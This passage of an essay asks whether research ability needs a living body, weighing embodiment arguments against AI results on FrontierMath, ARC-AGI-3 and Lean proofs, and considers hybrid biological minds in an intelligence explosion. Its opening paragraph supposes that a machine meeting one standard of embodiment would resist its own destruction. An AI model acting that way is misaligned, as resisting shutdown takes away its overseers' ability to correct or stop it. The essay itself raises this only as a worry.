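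Some supporters of embodiment would say that a robot body isn't what matters. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that having a body is trivial, and that being embodied means continually working to preserve and revise it. By this standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a walking robot. The standard doesn't exclude machines, but a machine that met it would resist its own destruction, and many people who worry about AI would strongly prefer not to build one.

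### What have machines managed without bodies?

Mathematics is a useful test of these objections because Gödel's theorem is about mathematics, and some supporters of embodiment think mathematical ability also starts with the body. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* describes the view that people can imagine complicated geometrical figures only because they first learned about direction and gesture by moving around.

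FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The problems also have definite answers, and people chose them.

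In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (2026) published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Gödel's theorem limits what formal systems like Lean can prove, but they can evidently still prove a lot of mathematics.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday adaptability. Players get unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that six months later Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects any company's model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that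 used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fair comparison with other models, but the improvement suggests that many of the failures with the standard software came from losing track of earlier moves rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

These results are strong evidence against the broadest objections about capability. If a program with no living body can solve hard mathematical problems and learn an unfamiliar game, those abilities don't require a living body. The programs may have acquired their grasp of space from text written by people, as a defender of embodiment could point out, but they can still use it.

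All three tests took place inside a computer, so they don't refute Heylighen's narrower point about skill in the physical world. They don't show that a machine could dissect a mouse brain, repair a leaking pump or notice that a cell culture smells wrong. They also don't show that it would choose good problems for itself. Research on software needs little physical skill, but a machine would need a lot of it, or help from people, to improve its own chips.

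### What if research needed living tissue?

If some ability essential to research turned out to require living tissue, perhaps judging which question is worth ten years' work, digital machines would get stuck below the level of the best human researchers, however many chips they had. Only biological or hybrid minds could then start an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers suspects that enhancing brains would be at best a first stage before people moved on to something faster. If intelligence depended on a living body, there would be nothing faster to move on to. Machines could still do the calculations and run the laboratories, but if every project needed one person to supply the essential judgement, a workforce growing at 4 per cent a year could start only 4 per cent more projects each year. Improving human brains would become the main way to speed up progress, because better judgement would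 make all the machines more useful.

A hybrid might avoid some of the delay if the ability needed only living tissue and not a whole person. Laboratories can already grow neurons on chips, but only in cultures of roughly hundreds of thousands of cells, and larger pieces of tissue are hard to supply with oxygen and nutrients. Nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, so each new one would need its own training. If biologists learned to grow much larger cultures, a hybrid explosion would probably be faster than one that depended on children growing up, but slower than one in software.

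Even some of the leading sceptics about machine consciousness don't insist that it requires human biology. Block thinks the mechanism matters rather than the material, so he allows that something like a neuron might work with different chemicals. Seth says life need not be based on carbon. If an ability that machines lack depended on such a mechanism or on being alive, engineers might one day build an artificial organism that had it.

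Nobody has identified an ability that depends on a living body. A machine's failure at a task today is weak evidence that the task requires one, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March 2026 show. Emulating a good scientist's entire brain would be a much better test. If the emulation reproduced all her neurons' signals and still couldn't do her research, something about living tissue would probably be responsible. That test is a long way off, because the best models of even a fly's brain still can't learn.
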